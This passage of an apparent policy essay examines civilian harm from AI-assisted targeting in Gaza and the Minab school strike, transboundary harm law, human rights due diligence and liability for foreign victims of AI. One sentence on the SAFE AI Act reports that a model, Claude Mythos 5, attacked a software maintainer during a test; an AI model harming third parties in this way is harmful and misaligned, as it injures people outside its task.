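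Long-range weapons remove much of this dilemma. When a ship fires a missile from hundreds of kilometres away, rechecking the target usually takes an analyst's time but doesn't endanger soldiers. Delay can still endanger troops if the target is about to fire, as in the rocket example, but that is rarely true of a building that has been in a database for years.

### Casualty allowances in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war that began in October 2023, the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant the system marked, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. A check had reportedly found the system right about 90% of the time. One officer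 said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

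The evidence for the allowance is stronger than the evidence about Lavender. In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike, even against low-ranking fighters. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had rarely accepted such numbers. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but said its forces had followed the law.

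An allowance for civilian deaths can comply with the proportionality rule. Armies use such numbers to decide how senior the approving officer must be, and a strike below the limit still needs its own judgment. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. According to the *New York Times*, they proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved them all. The danger is that a busy officer will assume any strike below the limit is proportionate. Twenty civilian deaths might not be excessive in a strike on a general planning an offensive, but they are very hard to defend when the target is one junior fighter at home with his family.

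A 10% error rate makes this worse. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes on people whom a system has marked, and each strike also kills three bystanders. If the system is right 90% of the time, 100 strikes are aimed at civilians:

100 × (1 + 3) = 400

Those 400 people die for no military advantage at all. On paper, the army has killed 1,000 fighters, and each strike looks proportionate.

### The school in Minab

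On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead. The mission held the United States responsible. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

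The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of that base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it belonged to a group of more than 30 schools for children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions. The pupils were civilians even if their parents were Guard officers.

Anyone who looked could have learned that the building was a school. It had a website and had been online for years, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Satellite images from 2016 showed a new fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

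Only anonymous sources have described what happened inside the American military. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility. Maven, a targeting system built by the American company Palantir, then recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site beforehand, according to EconoTimes's account of the Bloomberg report.

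One analyst had noticed the school in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation. By the time of the war, Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence on the site, but it did not.

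CNN's sources instead said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had warned repeatedly that intelligence was old, and that senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software or different stages of the work. In both, the false label was in the records before Maven made its recommendation, so the evidence doesn't fully support the newsletter's headline. Maven more likely contributed by cutting the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, which left fewer chances for someone to look again.

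Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to find possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Even so, spending an hour checking each one would have taken about 1,000 hours, or one day for 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The site had been in the records for years, so analysts could have checked it before the war.

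In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, says he believes nobody checked, among other things, whether the site was still a military target and whether civilians were inside. Article 57 requires an attacker to check both. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported an American statement from March that "we never target civilians". This denies deliberate killing but does not address an accusation of failing to make those checks.

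The UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, as Anzalone (2026) recounts in *UN Report*. It therefore found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. News reports differ about which one. Some name an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes names an attack directed at a civilian object. Whether recklessness is enough for such a crime is disputed. The finding isn't legally binding, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

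According to Erfan, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that Maven was defective.

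Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. He plausibly didn't know, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and the Pentagon has had little reason to tell him since its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that, according to a US government legal brief, the Pentagon uses xAI's Grok in Maven for operations against Iran, but that doesn't show which model, if any, was used in targeting the school.

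The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported calls for publication in July. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that investigators found old intelligence, stale images and reliance on AI, but this account too comes from leaks. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to publish. Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, after the elections.

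### Human control

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to the Chinese account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

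Such a rule would matter if either country wanted to let weapons choose and attack targets on their own, but it probably would not have saved the school in Minab. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision there, and Bloomberg described Maven as informing human decisions. A person who approves a target in seconds, from a list built on false records, contributes little to the decision.

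A more useful agreement would specify what the person has to do. It could require that an officer look at a recent image of every building, see the date of the intelligence, and have enough time to reject the recommendation. Outsiders could hardly verify this during a war, but an investigator could check the system's logs afterwards.

### What peacetime assessment could borrow

AI companies could easily adopt equal civilian status, since most of their definitions of catastrophe already ignore nationality. Adopting the law's presumption in cases of doubt would change their risk assessments more. An attacker who can't tell whether a building is a school must treat it as one. A developer with no safety results in Tigrinya would have to assume that its model is dangerous in that language, at least for medical use, until tests showed otherwise. At present, assessors often treat missing evidence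 as a low probability of harm.

The duty to verify could also include checking that evidence is still current. Minab's records were probably accurate when someone wrote them. A risk assessment made at a model's launch can also go out of date, for example when hospitals start using a chatbot that its developer tested as a writing aid. The developer could recheck who is exposed before each major release or contract, and more thoroughly where lives depend on the answer. It could also apply the duty to cancel by withdrawing a service when reports show that the original estimate was wrong.

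The duty to choose the less harmful means would sometimes override a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose one version of a model brings benefits worth $100 billion and causes 40 expected deaths, while a safer version brings $98 billion and causes 5. At $13 million per death, the 35 additional deaths cost $455 million, which is less than the $2 billion in extra benefits, so the analysis favours the first version by about $1.5 billion. A rule modelled on Article 57 would require the safer version, because its benefits are similar and its harm is much smaller. Someone would still have to decide how close two benefits must be to count as similar.

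Proportionality is a bad model for peacetime. It permits an army to knowingly kill civilians if the target next door is valuable enough. Humanitarian law allows this because states would not obey a rule that made war impossible to fight. In peacetime, police may generally use lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life, and a company may not kill people to clear a site for a profitable factory. Peacetime regulators tolerate small risks of death spread over many people, as on the roads, but they don't let anyone cause nearly certain deaths to gain an advantage. A developer that asked only whether foreign deaths were "excessive" would adopt a weaker standard than the one it already has to meet.

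Humanitarian law also has the problem of self-assessment. The army that wants to strike estimates the harm, decides whether it is excessive and usually investigates its own mistakes. The people who could be harmed get no hearing beforehand. American AI law adds little protection for them, since California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. Nine months after the strike on Minab, the children's parents still had not been able to read the Pentagon's findings.

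## What is owed to people abroad, and who can enforce it

The law of war applies only once fighting starts. In peacetime, another rule of international law limits what a state may let people do on its territory if the damage would fall in another country. Lawyers call such damage transboundary harm, and the rule grew out of disputes about pollution. No international court has yet applied it to an AI model.

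### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to let a tribunal decide the dispute. In 1941 it ruled that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country, when the consequences are serious and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. A private company owned the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible. Canada paid a total of $428,000, or roughly $10 million in today's money, which is about a hundredth of the property loss needed for a risk to count as catastrophic under California's SB 53.

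A second case made the rule more general. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters blew up under two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court did not find that Albania had laid them. According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the judgment suggests two conditions: the state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing that harm.

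In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. The opinion was unanimous but is not binding. The court held that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate as well as pollution that crosses borders. Whether a risk is significant depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, considered together.

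The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had set out similar rules in 2001. Its articles cover both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster, and many researchers describe the danger from frontier AI in the second way. The Commission counts harm as "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) also covers countries that do not share a border, so an activity in California could count as a risk to Kenya.

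### What due diligence requires

A state meets its duty by acting with due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to foresee and prevent harm. It does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs, so it may owe nothing for an accident that happens despite those steps. Failing to take them can breach the duty even before anyone is hurt.

According to the climate opinion, the steps a state must take include passing suitable rules, enforcing them against private companies as well as public bodies, and actively seeking the scientific information it needs to judge the risk. It may not wait for certainty when there are plausible signs of danger. The standard also rises with a state's means, so the United States would owe more than Rwanda. If a similar standard applied to AI, a rich government that had read the evidence on unsafe answers in Swahili could hardly defend doing nothing by saying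 that nobody had measured the harm precisely.

Due diligence can also require a state to assess effects across the border. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina complained about a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The court held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may do significant harm in another country. It left the content of the assessment largely to the state where the activity takes place.

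The outcome shows that a breach may have few consequences for the state responsible. The court found that Uruguay should have informed Argentina before authorising the works, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. It treated the finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, so the mill kept operating and Uruguay paid no compensation. The court also found that the agreements on which Argentina relied created no duty to consult the people living nearby.

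The 2001 articles offer more protection to the people at risk. A state that expects significant harm abroad should notify the other country, share its assessment and wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity. The two states should then consult, but the affected country gets no veto (International Law Commission, 2001). Under Article 15, the state where the activity takes place may not discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury when it gives people access to its courts, so a Kenyan victim should be able to use a Californian court on the same terms as a Californian.

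The Commission's 19 articles are not a treaty. The Commission recommended that the General Assembly draw up a convention from them, according to the United Nations' *Law Commission Chairman Sees Prevention as Primary Aim*, but the Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). Courts treat some of the articles, including the basic duty of prevention, as stating law that already binds states. Article 15 has much weaker support in state practice.

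### Whether the rule covers AI

The main obstacle is that Article 1 limits the articles to harm an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude disputes over matters such as interest rates and trade policy, which can also hurt people abroad. The table applies the rule to six kinds of AI harm.

| Harm abroad | Is there a physical link? | Does the rule apply? |
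|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions from a data centre | Yes | Yes |
| An epidemic from a pathogen that a model helped someone make | Yes, but through a criminal's act | Arguably |
| Deaths after a model attacks a power grid | Yes, but the attack travels as data | Arguably, and more clearly if the state knew |
| One patient's injury from a mistranslated prescription | Yes | Probably not, because the harm is too small for a dispute between states |
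| Savings stolen in an automated scam | No | Not under the 2001 articles |
| Fake sexual images of a stranger | No | Not under the 2001 articles |

The law is therefore clearer about smoke from an AI company's generators than about its model's answers. A lawyer could avoid the physical test by relying on the Albanian case, which concerned the rights of other states in general. But that argument requires showing that the government knew about the harmful use, and a government may know very little about how people abroad use a model.

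States already disagree about how the Albanian rule applies to cyberattacks. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, but only as a voluntary norm. UNIDIR notes that under the group's 2021 report, states should act once they are aware of an attack or someone has notified them in good faith, but have no duty to monitor everything on their networks. A country under attack from a model hosted in the United States could at least notify the US government, which could then no longer claim that it didn't know.

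According to Just Security, an American law journal, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow developers to build and deploy AI agents. The International Law Commission may provide some clarity through its work on due diligence, which it took up as a separate topic in 2025. The first report by its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, appeared in April 2026 and leaves open whether the work will extend to digital technology.

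Private companies build most frontier models, and their conduct does not automatically count as the state's. But under the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change, a state can breach its own obligations by failing to regulate private companies. The opinion also helps when several states contribute to the same damage, because the injured state can pursue one of them without pursuing all.

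Causation is harder to prove. To get compensation, a state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its loss. Scientists can estimate each country's share of past emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Nothing similar exists for AI. If criminals in one country use a model from a second to rob people in a third, investigators need records of what the model did and some idea of what the criminals could have done without it.

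The 2001 articles also leave a practical gap because they assume that a government authorises a dangerous activity in advance, as it does with a pulp mill. American developers normally need no permit to release a model, so officials make no decision that would require them to prepare an assessment or notify anyone.

### The duty to protect life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive a duty to regulate AI in another way. They argue that the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the damage could be serious and irreversible, has become a general principle of international law. They then apply it to the right to life, which nearly every state accepts.

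Under the right to life, states must not kill people arbitrarily and must protect them from foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state can break this duty to protect even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, it considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. European judges have applied the duty to rubbish tips and reservoirs near people's homes, where they expect states to license and supervise the operator.

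Druzin and colleagues add that the duty crosses borders. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights wrote in 2017 that a state can be responsible when activities inside its territory cause significant damage to people outside it. They conclude from these steps that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely that is.

The conclusion is plausible, but some steps toward it are weaker than others. Lawyers still dispute whether precaution is a general principle. In the climate opinion, precaution served as a guide to what due diligence requires, and in *Pulp Mills* the court refused to let it shift the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues want developers to prove their models are safe before selling them, but concede that this reading of precaution lacks enough international support.

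The duty to people abroad is also contested. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate case that six young people from Portugal had brought against 32 other countries. It held that those countries did not owe the six protection merely because their emissions affected Portugal. The United States denies that its main human rights treaty obligations extend beyond its territory, the same position it takes on surveillance.

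A duty to people abroad hardly matters for extinction, since a government would have to prevent that for its own citizens' sake. A separate duty is needed when a danger would mostly spare the country that creates it, such as an AI-driven collapse of mobile payments in East Africa. The argument from extinction does not cover that case, although the right to life might if people died.

### Getting a government into court

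A clear duty is of limited use if nobody can sue to enforce it. The International Court of Justice can hear disputes only between states that have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. So Kenya could sue either country over an AI disaster only if a treaty allowed it or that country agreed, as Canada did over the smelter.

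A victim cannot sue in the court herself. Her government decides whether to take up her claim, and it may prefer to protect a trade deal. If she belongs to a minority that the government persecutes, it will probably not help her. For climate damage, the court held that even a state that has suffered no injury may complain, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere. No court has said the same about AI, although the reasoning might extend to an engineered pandemic.

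Druzin and colleagues see more promise in human rights bodies, which already hear complaints from individuals. But the Human Rights Committee can consider individuals' complaints only against states that have agreed to allow them, and neither the United States nor China has. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepts petitions against the United States, but the American government treats its findings as recommendations.

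### What companies owe

International human rights law does not bind companies directly. The closest substitute is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 but which are not legally binding. Under the principles, every company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, look for such harm in its own work and its business relationships, and help repair what it has caused. This responsibility covers anyone whose rights the company affects, so it applies equally to people abroad who don't use the company's products and to customers at home.

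In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (2025), Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, most of whom have worked at Google, recommend these principles as a basis for AI risk management. They explain that severity under the principles depends on how many people are affected, how grave the harm is and whether anyone can put it right. Harm to a few people can be severe if it is grave or permanent, so 60 wrongful deportations would matter even though they kill nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. Allison-Hope and colleagues also point out that the EU's AI Act does not refer to the principles.

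The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published guidance in early 2026 on how companies that build or use AI can follow its standards for multinational companies. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive guidance of its kind. AusNCP is Australia's national contact point, one of the offices that governments signed up to the standards must run to hear complaints about multinational companies. A complainant can live anywhere and does not have to be a customer. The office can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order a company to pay.

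The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 would turn some of these expectations into law, but European legislators have since cut it back. Under the version they agreed in December 2025, companies must comply from July 2029, and the directive covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. It also removes a common European right for victims to sue, so whether they can sue will depend on each country's law.

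The directive is also better suited to factories than to AI models. It covers a company's suppliers, but downstream it covers only businesses that distribute, transport or store the product for the company. An AI developer would have to look into the treatment of Kenyan workers who label its training data, but its duty to a Kenyan harmed by a customer's use of the model is much less certain.

### Human rights impact assessments

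A human rights impact assessment is the usual way to put the Guiding Principles into practice. The assessors first decide which product, country and period to examine. They then collect evidence, including interviews with people who might be harmed, and assess the likely effects on each relevant right, such as privacy, health or a fair trial. They rank the harms by severity, propose ways to prevent or repair them, assign someone to do the work, and check later whether it helped.

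| Step | Human rights impact assessment | Frontier safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People and their rights | What the model can do |
| Main evidence | Interviews, local records, legal standards | Capability tests, attacks on safeguards |
| Which harms get priority | The most severe for those affected, even if they are few | Those that could reach a catastrophic level |
| Role of people outside the company | Affected people should be consulted | Mostly experts and government testers |
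| After harm occurs | The company should help repair it | The company investigates and changes its safeguards |

For the mistranslated prescription, a rights assessor would visit hospitals and ask patients how they read their notes. A frontier tester would probably never come across it. But hospital interviews don't show whether the model can help design a virus, and rights assessors can easily overlook a disaster that nobody has experienced. A company that sells a powerful model to hospitals abroad therefore has reason to do both a rights assessment and frontier testing.

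Rights assessments can also come too late, as Facebook's did in Myanmar. Companies usually choose and pay the assessors, and nothing in the Guiding Principles forces companies to follow the advice. An assessment of a new model would be most useful before the company signs its first contract in a country, while it can still refuse some uses.

### One patient's claim

Suppose a hospital in Mombasa uses an app to translate discharge notes into Swahili. A small Kenyan company built the app on an American developer's model. The app changes "half a tablet" of a blood thinner to "two tablets", and a patient who follows the instructions has a brain bleed. She has never used the app or agreed to its terms.

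Her simplest course is to sue the hospital and the Kenyan company in Kenya, where the courts have jurisdiction over both. The hospital owed her a duty of care, but it may say that it relied on the software, and the company may have little money. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives a similar example from Southeast Asia and concludes that the law is relatively clear about the local firm but unsettled about the foreign supplier of the model.

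She could ask the Kenyan court to hear her claim against the developer too, since the injury happened in Kenya. The cases against Meta suggest that it might agree. If she won, she would probably have to enforce the judgment in California, where the developer keeps its assets. California courts generally enforce foreign money judgments, but they may refuse if the foreign court had no proper authority over the defendant. A developer that never sold anything in Kenya, and only published a model that the local company downloaded, would have a good argument that the Kenyan court lacked that authority.

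She could instead sue in California from the start. The developer would probably ask the judge to send the case to Kenya, arguing that the witnesses and records are there. In 1991 the California Supreme Court approved such a request in suits by the families of two men, one from Norway and one from Sweden, who had died after receiving heart valves made in California. Ten years earlier, the US Supreme Court held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than an American's. That rule is hard to reconcile with Article 15 of the 2001 articles, which would bar discrimination based on residence.

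Sending a case abroad can greatly change its value. In 1984, gas from a plant in Bhopal, India, controlled by the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. India wanted the victims' claims heard in New York, partly because it doubted that its own courts could handle them. An American judge sent the claims to India, and the Indian government settled with Union Carbide for $470 million.

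Kenyan law would probably apply to the Mombasa case wherever she sued, because courts often apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. This prevents the developer from choosing a country with weak protection by moving its offices. But awards are likely to be much smaller than in California, perhaps too small to pay an expert witness.

### What she would have to prove

She would have to show what the app wrote, that it caused her injury, and that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The printed note, if she had kept it, would show what the app wrote. To show that the fault came from the model and not from the Kenyan company's instructions to it, she would need records that only the two companies hold. A party to a lawsuit abroad can ask an American federal court to order a person or company in the United States to hand over evidence, but this would help her only if the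 developer still had the records.

If the note is lost, she may have to rely on statistics. Suppose 2% of patients on this drug suffer a bleed without the app and 5% suffer one with it. The share of bleeds among the app's patients that the app caused is:

(5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 60%

A court that asks whether the app more likely than not caused her bleed could find for her. If the rate with the app were 3%, the share would be (3 − 2) ÷ 3, or about 33%, and she would lose. Among 100,000 patients, the app would have caused 1,000 extra bleeds, but none of the 3,000 people with a bleed could prove from the statistics that the app caused theirs.

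The EU has tried to ease this burden. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets judges order companies to disclose evidence and sometimes presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. The patient in Mombasa would gain little from the directive, since European courts would also normally apply Kenyan law to an injury in Kenya.

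Claims for damage to reputation have their own problems. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not go through with it. He spoke English, held public office and had press attention, so most people in a poorer country with a similar complaint would find it harder even to begin.

### An American draft law, and compensation without a lawsuit

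In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This provision fits the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 attacked during a test better than the patient in Mombasa, because a mistranslation may not count as an action. The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

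Congress would also need to state explicitly that third parties abroad are included. American courts presume that federal laws apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In 2016 the Supreme Court limited private lawsuits under a law against organised crime to injuries suffered in the United States. One sentence in the draft could prevent a similar limit for AI.

Compensation funds avoid much of the argument about fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in poorer countries could claim from an international scheme for serious vaccine injuries without proving that the manufacturer had been careless. Tran compares this with nuclear power, where European treaties make the plant's operator liable for accidents whoever was at fault, so victims know whom to claim from. Under the Paris Convention, up to €1.5 billion is available for claims: at least €700 million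 from the operator's insurance, another €500 million from the state where the plant stands and €300 million from the member states together.

An AI fund would be harder to design because a nuclear plant has one operator, whereas the Mombasa case involved a developer, an app company and a hospital, and the one closest to the patient had the least money. Making the developer pay for everything would protect the patient but might give the hospital less reason to check its notes. Tran also warns that public money could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits. A levy on the largest developers would meet that objection, but someone would still have to decide how much a Kenyan's injury is worth compared with an American's.

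### A say before the harm occurs

Compensation comes too late for someone who has died, and it gives people no say in the release. The all-affected principle would give them a say, but most proposals give one to governments instead.

A regional testing body, such as the African institute that Orembo proposes, would give countries their own evidence, but it would not oblige developers to do anything unless its members made a good result a condition of sale. African governments could start with their own purchases by agreeing that public hospitals and schools will buy only models the institute has tested in the language people there use. Acting together would give them more leverage, because a developer could ignore one small ministry of health more easily than twenty.

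Environmental law offers a working example of how people abroad could be notified and consulted before an AI model is released. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a country that plans a project such as a nuclear plant to notify neighbours it could seriously harm, and to give the public there a chance to comment equivalent to the one its own public gets. The convention does not cover software, and the United States signed but never ratified it. No treaty requires a developer to notify anyone abroad before releasing a model.

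A version for AI would have to be much faster, because the six-month wait in the 2001 articles is longer than many models remain among the most capable. The American testing scheme already allows officials up to 30 days with a new model, and a developer could use that time to send a summary of expected harms to the countries where it expects heavy use. The summary would have to leave out details that could help an attacker. Governments that received it could warn their hospitals, ask for a missing test, or object publicly, but they could not stop the release.

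Unlike nearly every other forum, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes all member states. It met in Geneva in July 2026, and Lampell spoke at its session on human rights for an organisation that promotes civil society (*Human Rights and AI Governance*, 2026). The scientific panel that found AI less safe in poorly resourced languages is meant to inform the Dialogue. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the UN could at least broker agreements in areas such as health, and at most help to spread enforceable rules. The Dialogue does not currently oblige governments to do anything, and its mandate excludes military AI.

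On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A secretary-general cannot compel states to negotiate, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to press for the framework. If states negotiate, it could fill several gaps in existing law by covering non-physical harm, requiring notice to affected countries and giving foreign victims equal access to courts. The countries whose participation would matter most are those with the most frontier developers, which would also have the most to lose from such terms.

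The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from the same month, has fewer participants but includes companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

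The alerts could still help people in countries that had no part in the Call. If a developer learned that its model was changing doses in Swahili, a public warning would reach the hospital in Mombasa as quickly as one in Marseille, but a warning sent only to the other signatories might never reach the Mombasa hospital.
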